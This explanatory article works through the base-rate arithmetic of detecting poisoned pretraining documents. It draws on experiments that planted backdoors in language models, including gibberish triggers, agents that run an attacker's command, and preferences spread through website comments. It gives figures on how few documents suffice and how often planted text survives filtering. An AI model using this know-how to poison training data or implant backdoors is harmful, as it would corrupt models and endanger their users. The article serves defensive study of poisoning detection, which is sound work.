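# Base rates and false positives in detecting poisoned pretraining documents

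## What is being detected, and how detection is scored

Data poisoning means deliberately planting documents in a language model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is especially vulnerable because most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. One defence is to run a detector over the text before training and remove whatever it flags. But when poisoned documents are rare enough, even a good detector flags mostly harmless ones, a problem familiar to doctors and network-security teams. Calculating how serious this problem is takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it requires some facts about how a training corpus is assembled and some definitions that even specialists confuse.

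### From crawl to corpus

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a model first learns. It usually starts as a copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the fairly standard steps that follow: software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rule-based quality checks and then removes near-duplicates. Some newer pipelines add a classifier that scores quality.

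Most of the crawled text is never used to train the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language model, gives unusually full figures. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left (billions) | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rule-based filters and an English-language filter | 38.7 | 15% |
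| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 | 1.2% |

The rule-based filters removed the most documents. Length limits alone removed 103.4 billion, about 40% of the starting pool. Removing duplicates loses less text than the document count suggests, because one copy of each text is kept. About one in 80 crawled documents remained at the end.

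The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar, newer pipeline. Removing exact duplicates reduces its 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion. Later steps reduce the remaining text from 111 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 9.7 trillion, excluding non-English text, which the team processed separately.

Because filtering removes so much text, the rarity of poisoned documents depends on where in the pipeline it is measured. If a fixed number of poisoned documents all survived the Olmo 3 filters, their share of the final mix would be 80 times their share of the crawl. Developers already discard so much that if a detector wrongly removed a few per cent more, the extra volume would be hard to notice. The volume also doesn't show whose text is removed, and filters of this kind affect some writers more than others.

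### What counts as poison

A poisoned document is one that somebody deliberately placed in the corpus to give the trained model an unwanted behaviour. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that the model acts normally until a particular string or situation, called the trigger, switches the planted behaviour on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors with a few hundred documents. They point out that ordinary evaluations of a finished model can miss a backdoor because the behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour, which is a good reason to look for poisoned documents before training instead of looking for the damage afterwards.

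Cruder material is already on the web. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. Two are tarpits, which feed a crawler endless generated pages to waste its time. The third is a poisoning service, which gives the crawler text and code that reads normally but is wrong. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset.

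Finding poisoned documents takes a detector built for the purpose, because ordinary quality filters mostly measure form. When Zhang and colleagues ran the poisoning service's code through a public curation pipeline, 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code from GitHub, even though 66.5% of the service's samples contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic.

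### Scores and thresholds

A document-level detector gives each document a score that is higher for more suspicious text. The output is a score rather than a label of "poisoned" or "clean" because the features being measured occur in both kinds of document. Random-looking strings, heavy repetition and high perplexity (meaning that a language model predicts the text poorly) can all be found in clean documents. The scores of the two groups therefore overlap, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a document is flagged.

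Corpus builders often make this kind of choice. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, started with a classifier that scores how likely a document is to be English, with a cut-off at 0.65. About 40% of all crawled documents passed it. The choice of rules and cut-offs can greatly change how much text is kept. *CuraWeb* (2026) adapted the traditional filtering rules, let mathematics, science and code bypass them, and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents. The traditional rules at their usual thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion.

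One way to set the threshold for detecting poison is to score text that is presumably clean. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for documents that a model looks up while answering a question, rather than for pretraining documents. The method scores a set of reference texts and rejects any new text that scores above a high percentile of theirs. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, 5% of the reference texts will fail by construction. The threshold therefore determines how much clean text is lost, at least for text that resembles the reference set.

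Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned text but also flags more clean text. The threshold in use is the detector's operating point, and each error rate below describes the detector only at a given operating point.

### Four outcomes, four rates

Once the threshold is set, every document falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a poisoned document that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a clean document that the detector flags, and a true negative is one that it does not flag. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes the same two errors in people reading email, who may mistake a legitimate message for phishing (a false positive) or a phishing message for a legitimate one (a false negative).

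Four rates summarise the counts:

- **Recall** is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags: true positives divided by all poisoned documents.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of clean documents that the detector flags: false positives divided by all clean documents.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are in fact poisoned: true positives divided by all flagged documents.
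- **Prevalence**, or base rate, is the share of all documents that are poisoned.

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of clean documents. The share of flagged documents that are clean is a different figure, and it can be far larger.

Take 10,000 documents with a prevalence of 1 in 100, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
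|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged documents, 90 are poisoned and 495 are clean, which gives a precision of about 15%. Precision is this low even though the detector performed at its stated rates. There were 99 clean documents for every poisoned one, so the 5% of clean documents that were flagged outnumber the 90% of poisoned documents that were caught.

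Security researchers have used the phrase "false alarm rate" for both figures. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers that divide the false alarms by all harmless items, papers that divide them by all alarms, and others whose formula counts missed attacks, which raise no alarm. The detector above would have a false alarm rate of 5% under the first formula and 85% under the second. Erbacher also wants researchers to drop accuracy, the share of all items that a detector labels correctly, because it mostly reflects how the detector handles harmless items. The detector above has an accuracy of about 95%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 99%.

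### Bayes' rule in odds form

The general relation takes three lines. Let *N* be the number of documents, *p* the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

true positives = *N* × *p* × *r*

false positives = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

true positives ÷ false positives = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*r* ÷ *f*]

The last line is Bayes' rule in odds form. The left side is the odds that a flagged document is poisoned. The first bracket is the odds that any document is poisoned before the detector is run. It is multiplied by the second bracket, the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by false-positive rate. Precision equals the odds on the left side divided by one plus those odds.

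In the example, the odds that a document is poisoned are 1 to 99 before the flag, and the likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, after the flag. This is a probability of 2 ÷ 13, the same 15% as before.

The likelihood ratio holds everything that a flag has to tell about a document, and prevalence enters separately. So the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on where somebody runs it:

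| Prevalence | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 2 to 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 2 to 11 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 2 to 111 | 1.8% |

The top row is there because researchers do test on such mixtures. Erbacher mentions an intrusion-detection test set in which 40% of the items were attacks. A precision of 92% on that kind of set is a very poor guide to precision on real traffic or a real corpus. Recall and false-positive rate carry over better if the documents in use resemble the ones in the test, but that is a big assumption.

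Enriching a test set with positives can be justified because a random sample of a corpus may contain too few of them to measure recall. The Reflection Team had this problem with a detector for pages on which its text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team oversampled pages likely to show the fault, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the final figures describe the whole corpus.

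Those figures show the effect of prevalence in a working pipeline. The repetition detector has 92.0% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.06%. A second detector, for blank or faded pages, has 96.5% recall and the same false-positive rate. Their likelihood ratios are therefore similar, roughly 1,500 and 1,600. But precision is 89.5% for the first and 98.2% for the second, so a repetition flag is wrong about six times as often as a blank-page flag. Most of this difference comes from prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the figures imply that about 1 in 30 pages is blank or faded, and only about 1 in 180 has the repetition fault.

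The rule also applies to quality filters. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the curation pipeline removed 6.4% of the poisoning service's code and 5.0% of ordinary code. As a poison detector, it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so removal by such a filter is next to no evidence that a file was poisoned.

The number of documents, *N*, cancels out of the odds, so a larger corpus does not by itself lower precision. It does produce more false positives, which someone has to handle. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that people who built intrusion detectors were neglecting prevalence, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher later calculated how many analysts a network would need to handle its false alarms. A network taking in 2.5 terabytes a day receives about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raise false alarms, that is about 443,000 an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst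 per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for poison in documents that a model looks up, warns that false alerts outnumber true detections when attacks are rare, unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. For at least half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the odds after a flag must be at least 1 to 1, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule, the false-positive rate can be no higher than the recall times the odds before the flag. At a prevalence of 1 in 100 and 90% recall, the limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.9%. When poison is rare, this limit is almost exactly proportional to prevalence, so poison that is ten times rarer requires a false-positive rate about ten times lower.

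## How rare poisoned documents are: the 250-document experiments

Nobody has counted the poisoned documents in a real corpus. Researchers have instead added known numbers of poisoned documents to their own corpora, trained models on the result and looked for the smallest number that changes a model's behaviour.

### How many documents it takes

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million (600M), 2 billion (2B), 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens and the 600M model on 12 billion. To separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Each corpus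 contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

The planted behaviour was simple, with the model writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

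The 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the behaviour in both. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far. The behaviour began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7B and 13B models, and after about 150 to 250 in the 600M model, whether its corpus was half the usual size, the usual size or double.

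Souly and colleagues found a similar result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training an existing 6.9B model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly on the rate.

### From token share to document share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13B model's training text and 0.0035% of the 600M model's. Prevalence, however, is a share of documents, and the conversion needs the average length of both kinds:

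document share ≈ token share × (mean length of all documents ÷ mean length of poisoned documents)

If the average document in the corpus has 1,000 tokens, which is a round figure and not a measurement, the 13B model's 260 billion tokens are 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents are 0.96 parts per million (ppm). The share would be about 0.5 ppm if the average were 500 tokens and 1.9 ppm if it were 2,000, so one in a million is right to within a factor of about two over that range.

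| Training text | Documents, at 1,000 tokens each | Token share of 250 poisoned documents | Document share | One poisoned document in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 12 million | 35 ppm | 21 ppm | 48,000 |
| 40 billion tokens (2B model) | 40 million | 10.5 ppm | 6.3 ppm | 160,000 |
| 140 billion tokens (7B model) | 140 million | 3.0 ppm | 1.8 ppm | 560,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 260 million | 1.6 ppm | 0.96 ppm | 1.04 million |
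| 15 trillion tokens (not tested) | 15 billion | 0.028 ppm | 0.017 ppm | 60 million |

The last row extrapolates to a corpus about 1.5 times the size of the 9.7 trillion tokens that the Reflection Team kept for its model. It shows how rare the poison would be if somebody planted 250 documents, but not whether 250 would still be enough, because a corpus of that size has 58 times as much text as the largest one in the experiments.

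### Why earlier work used percentages

Before these experiments, researchers usually described an attack by the percentage of the training data it required. The main example is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who traced crawler traps). They trained models of 600M to 7B parameters on 100 billion tokens each and assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of those tokens. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For the gibberish attack, they also lowered the rate in tenfold steps to 0.0001%, and the effect was clear at 0.001% and above.

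All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so a given percentage of poison always meant the same number of poisoned tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered. If the percentage matters, the threat seems to fade as corpora grow, because poisoning 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus takes 15 billion tokens.

The 2024 results fit the 2025 ones quite well when converted from percentages to token counts. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The 420,000 tokens that worked for Souly and colleagues fall between the two. The comparison is rough because the 2024 team measured the effect after post-training and the 2025 team measured it before.

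### A harder behaviour takes more

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous one. The team trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent was supposed to run a command chosen by the attacker. One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and the other was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request.

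A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the attack on the 4B agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary string and 10.5% with the rare one, averaged over three runs. In single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

The team then lowered the poisoning rate for the 4B model, using only the rare string and one run per rate. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The paper's abstract mentions the 92% result and the 0.0005% result in the same sentence, but they come from different triggers, so the 1.4% is comparable to the 20.0%, not the 92%.

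An effect of 1.4% means that the poisoned model produced the command on about 14 of 1,000 test prompts. The effect is probably real, because models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned model did not produce it on the same tasks without the trigger. But the runs are little help in judging how the effect depends on the number of documents. The attack worked better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which makes no sense, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in single runs. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the effect ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs that differed only in their random seed.

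Some additional single runs, with a smaller corpus for the smaller models, add to the picture. These are the success rates with the rare string at the end of post-training:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary string, 250 documents had no effect on a model of any of the three sizes in five attempts to plant this behaviour, although the same number of documents reliably planted gibberish in a 13B model.

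Document length affects the base rate here too. If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, each has about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. At 1,000 tokens per ordinary document, the corpus holds 100 million documents, so the poisoned ones are 25 ppm of documents but only 5 ppm of tokens. On the same assumptions, the 0.1% attack used about 500,000 documents, or one in every 200 in the corpus.

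### Frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time). The largest model had 13B parameters in the gibberish experiments and 4B in the agent experiments. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because at a poisoning rate of 0.1% their more effective attack grew stronger from 0.6B to 4B parameters. With the ordinary string, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Other evidence suggests the opposite. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over another in models of 65M to 1.3B parameters. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, the effect before post-training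 was about equally strong at all sizes. After post-training, the smallest model retained about 40% of it and the two largest less than 15%. The studies differ too much in behaviours and training for either trend to refute the other. All of these models are also small, so it would be unwise to extrapolate either trend to a model hundreds of times larger.

Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they simulated post-training on a small scale, clean examples removed most or all of the effect. Their result is best read as the number of documents that can plant a simple behaviour in a moderately sized pretrained model, before post-training.

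### How much recall a defender needs

A detector does not have to catch every poisoned document. It has to catch enough of them that the rest do no harm. Suppose that *M* poisoned documents reach the detector, and that a model can read up to *k* of them without acquiring the behaviour. A detector with recall *r* misses *M* × (1 − *r*) documents on average. For that number to be no greater than *k*, the recall must satisfy:

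*r* ≥ 1 − *k* ÷ *M*

For the gibberish attack, *k* can be set at 100, a number of poisoned documents with which the attack failed at every model size. The table uses this value for the 13B model's corpus of 260 million documents.

| Poisoned documents reaching the detector | Prevalence | Recall needed if 100 are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.96 ppm | 60% |
| 500 | 1.9 ppm | 80% |
| 2,500 | 9.6 ppm | 96% |
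| 25,000 | 96 ppm | 99.6% |

A recall of 60% is a modest target, but in practice it should be somewhat higher because the number of misses varies by chance. If each of 250 documents had an independent 40% chance of being missed, more than 100 would be missed almost half the time. A recall of about 66% would reduce the expected number of misses to 85, and more than 100 would then be missed only about 2% of the time.

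Independence is a generous assumption, because documents from one attack are likely to resemble each other, and a detector that misses one may well miss most of the others. A detector with an average recall of 60% over many attacks might catch nearly every document from six attacks in ten and almost none from the other four. The defender would then stop 60% of attacks, whereas under the formula all of them would fail. The formula should therefore use the detector's recall on the specific attack, but the defender usually doesn't know what that attack looks like.

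Hu and colleagues set a much stricter requirement, arguing that filters need "near-perfect recall" because the attacker needs so few documents. But by the formula, a small attack leaves the defender more room for error, since the attacker has few documents to spare. Recall has to be nearly perfect only when *M* is many times larger than *k*.

The paper's own runs can be used to check the claim that filtering needs near-perfect recall. If 250 poisoned documents are harmless, as they were in all five runs, a detector needs 90% recall against an attack of 2,500 documents and 99.95% against the roughly 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result. The 90% figure is uncertain because only one of the five runs used a 4B model, and that run used the ordinary string, while the 2,500-document attack used the rare one. Still, the claim is right for large attacks and too strong for small ones. Small attacks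 are hard to filter mainly because the poisoned documents are so rare that a detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate.

Hu and colleagues also point out that poison written as ordinary prose gives a filter little to detect. This is a good argument that a filter's achievable recall is limited, but it doesn't raise the recall a defender needs.

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents to compensate, but even an imperfect filter greatly increases the number needed. Getting 250 documents past a detector with 96% recall would take 6,250, which is 25 times as many as without a filter. With 99% recall, it would take 25,000, or 100 times as many. These figures assume that the detector's recall holds for the attacker's documents.

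The weakest part of the calculation is *k*. Researchers have a usable value only for the gibberish attack, which failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, so *k* lies somewhere between the two. Since the behaviour began to appear in the 7B and 13B models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, a defender who lets 100 through has little margin. The value also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages, changing the learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step) moved the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to make a hidden tool call, and in 161 runs no model learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 examples.

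What counts as harmless is also partly a judgement. An agent that runs a stranger's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts could be a serious problem if many people use it, whereas a model that writes gibberish at the same rate is a nuisance. A defender might reasonably set *k* lower for the command attack than for the gibberish attack.

### The true prevalence is unknown

All of these prevalences come from corpora that researchers poisoned themselves. In a corpus collected from the web, the true figure could be zero or far more than 1 ppm. Reading a random sample is not a practical way to measure it. At a prevalence of 1 ppm, reviewers would have to read about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of finding even one poisoned document, and they would have to recognise it. Even the tarpit pages in Common Crawl were found only because people had disclosed their addresses.

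In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a corpus. Earlier research had found that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia at the moments when it is copied for public release, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose code Zhang and colleagues used. An attacker could therefore alter about 0.27% of that data. But Wikipedia's share differs greatly between corpora. According to Graf and colleagues, it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind Olmo 3. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would poison about 44 ppm of the corpus.

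Graf and colleagues looked at a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They counted how many of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release had comments. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
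| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. About 4% of the comments an attacker managed to place would reach the training corpus. If an attacker placed 250 comments, about 10 would get in, far fewer than even the gibberish attack requires. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try between 100,000 and a million of them to get 250 documents into the corpus, allowing for a lower chance of success than they measured. They consider this feasible with automated commenting.

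The three filters remove most planted comments almost entirely because they remove most pages with comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text. Treated as a poison detector, the filters have a recall of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

The 0.13% is the chance that one attempt on a randomly chosen page ends with a poisoned document in the corpus, not the prevalence of poisoned documents. Calculating prevalence from it would require knowing how many attempts people make, which nobody knows. Graf and colleagues compare the figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but that comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. Their estimate also comes from a single set of filters, and it may be too high, because some sites block automated comments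 in ways that aren't visible in a saved page.

Whether poison survives also depends on its kind and the route it takes. Graf and colleagues examined automated advertising, another way to put text on other people's pages, and found that the ads' content never appeared in the plain text that crawlers such as Common Crawl's collect. They also tested having a language model rewrite the corpus, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed the gibberish kind of poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Some pipelines would therefore remove, by accident, the attack for which *k* is best established.

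Without a measured prevalence of poisoned documents, any calculation of a detector's precision has to assume one. A sensible choice is 1 ppm, because it corresponds to the smallest attack that worked on the largest model in these experiments. The same attack would make up a much smaller fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

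## A detector run on a billion documents with a thousand poisons

Computer-security researchers were looking for rare attacks in huge amounts of harmless data long before large language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how rarely an intrusion detector must raise false alarms for people to keep trusting it. He didn't know the true prevalence of intrusions either, so he assumed one and explained his reasoning, which makes the calculation easy to apply elsewhere.

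### Axelsson's network

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers would write about a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the detector examines 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. That is a prevalence of 20 ppm, about twenty times the prevalence in the smallest successful gibberish attack on the 13B model.

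At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises one false alarm a day. If it also catches both of the day's intrusions, two of its three alarms are real. With 70% recall, it catches an average of 1.4 intrusions a day, and 58% of its alarms are real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and even with perfect recall only about 2% of its alarms are real.

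A security officer could in theory look into 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson thought nobody would keep doing so when almost all of them were false. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people lose faith in a warning system by the time half its alarms are false, although nobody had run such a study on intrusion detection. He therefore set the requirement at 1 false alarm in 100,000 events.

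Few detectors tested by then came close to meeting the requirement. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so on Axelsson's network only about 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real. The best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, nearly met the requirement. Axelsson doubted this result would hold in practice because he suspected the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless traffic.

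In 2022, Erbacher looked at how much had changed and put the usual false-positive rate at around 1 in 100 for detectors that don't rely on signatures of known attacks, with rare exceptions around 1 in 1,000. On Axelsson's network, those rates would limit precision to 0.2% and 2%, respectively. Erbacher's figures are only a rough guide because he did not survey the field systematically, and many of his examples came from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search.

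Commercial products seem to do better, probably because many look for known attacks. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. About 52% of those alerts were false, close to the level at which Axelsson expected operators to give up.

A detector can perform almost perfectly in testing and still have this problem. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained models to recognise commands in which an attacker misuses programs that come with Windows. On test data, the models averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall. When he ran them on live commands from many computers, they raised far more false alarms than he expected, which he attributed to the base rate. He had balanced his data artificially. If half of the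 test items were malicious, his averages imply a false-positive rate of about 0.24%. At a prevalence of 20 ppm, the same models would have a precision of about 0.8%.

### The main example

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more data while the number of intrusions would not grow as fast. Similarly, pretraining corpora have grown, while the number of poisoned documents needed to make a model produce gibberish hardly changed between the smallest and largest models in the experiments.

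In a corpus of 1 billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, a detector with 90% recall catches 900 poisoned documents and misses 100. A defender needs roughly this recall if 100 poisoned documents are as harmless in a corpus this large as they were in the gibberish experiments.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents flagged per poisoned one caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
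| 5% | 50 million | 56,000 | 0.0018% |
| 1% | 10 million | 11,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 110 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.11 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99.9% of the flagged documents are clean. The rate Axelsson required, 1 in 100,000 (0.001%), would have been good enough for his network, but here it gives a precision of only 8%, because poisoned documents are twenty times rarer than intrusions were on his network.

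A defender can also start from the precision they want and solve for the false-positive rate. If *q* is the desired precision, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes:

*f* = *r* × [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*]

When 1 ppm of documents are poisoned and recall is 90%, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 to reach 1% precision and about 1 in 120,000 to reach 10%. For half of its flags to be right, the rate has to be about 1 in 1.1 million, and for 99% to be right, about 1 in 110 million.

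The formula also shows that precision depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector flags clean documents. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lets less poison through, but it raises the allowable false-positive rate by only 11%.

Large modern corpora require an even lower false-positive rate. At 0.02 ppm, roughly the prevalence of a 250-document attack on 15 trillion tokens, a billion documents contain only 20 poisoned ones. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in a million would catch 18 of them but also flag 1,000 clean documents, so its precision would fall from 47% to 1.8%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 56 million.

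### What happens when the threshold is raised

Each row of the table describes a different detector. Raising the threshold of the 1% detector would not turn it into the 1-in-a-million detector, because a higher threshold also lowers recall.

How much recall is lost depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow two bell curves of equal width. For a detector to have 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the average poisoned document must score 3.6 standard deviations above the average clean one. Raising the threshold on this detector has the following effect in the same billion documents:

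| False-positive rate | Recall | Poisoned documents missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 302 | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 544 | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 744 | 2.5% |
| 1 in a million | 13% | 874 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.6% | 944 | 36% |

No threshold gives the defender both enough recall and decent precision. Even at the strictest setting, most flagged documents are clean, and the detector misses more than 90% of the poisoned ones. To reach 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in a million, the average scores of clean and poisoned documents would have to be 6.0 standard deviations apart instead of 3.6.

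Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly. The web has plenty of strange but harmless text, such as product codes, broken tables and machine-generated lists, so very high scores among clean documents are probably more common than a bell curve predicts. If so, the defender would lose even more recall by raising the threshold.

### How common summary measures hide the problem

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was in the 10,000-document example. A detector that never flags anything makes 1,000 errors, and one with a false-positive rate of 1 in a million makes 1,100. The first therefore ranks higher on accuracy than every detector in the first table except the last.

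Researchers often use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The bell-curve detector above has an AUC of 0.995, which looks excellent.

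The AUC hides the problem because it gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. At a prevalence of 1 ppm, the rates that matter are almost all below 1 in a million. That region contributes at most one millionth to the AUC, so two detectors can have practically the same AUC even if only one of them works at this prevalence. Axelsson dealt with this by cutting off one of his plots at a false-positive rate of 5% and another at 0.01%.

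An experiment on a related problem shows that ranking methods by AUC can even put them in the wrong order. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for telling whether a language model had trained on a given document. The researchers inserted one document from each of several thousand matched pairs into the training data of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and held out the other. They compared the trained model with a twin trained on neither. One score measures how much more probable a document is under the trained model than under the twin. Another adjusts this for how noisy the measurement is in each document.

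The plain and adjusted scores had nearly the same AUC, at 0.767 and 0.778. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain score caught 0.19% of the inserted documents and the adjusted score caught 2.94%, about fifteen times as many. A combination of the plain score and another method had the highest AUC of the three, at 0.816, so someone choosing by AUC would have picked it to find rare documents. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 5.0% of the inserted documents, while the adjusted score caught 8.8%.

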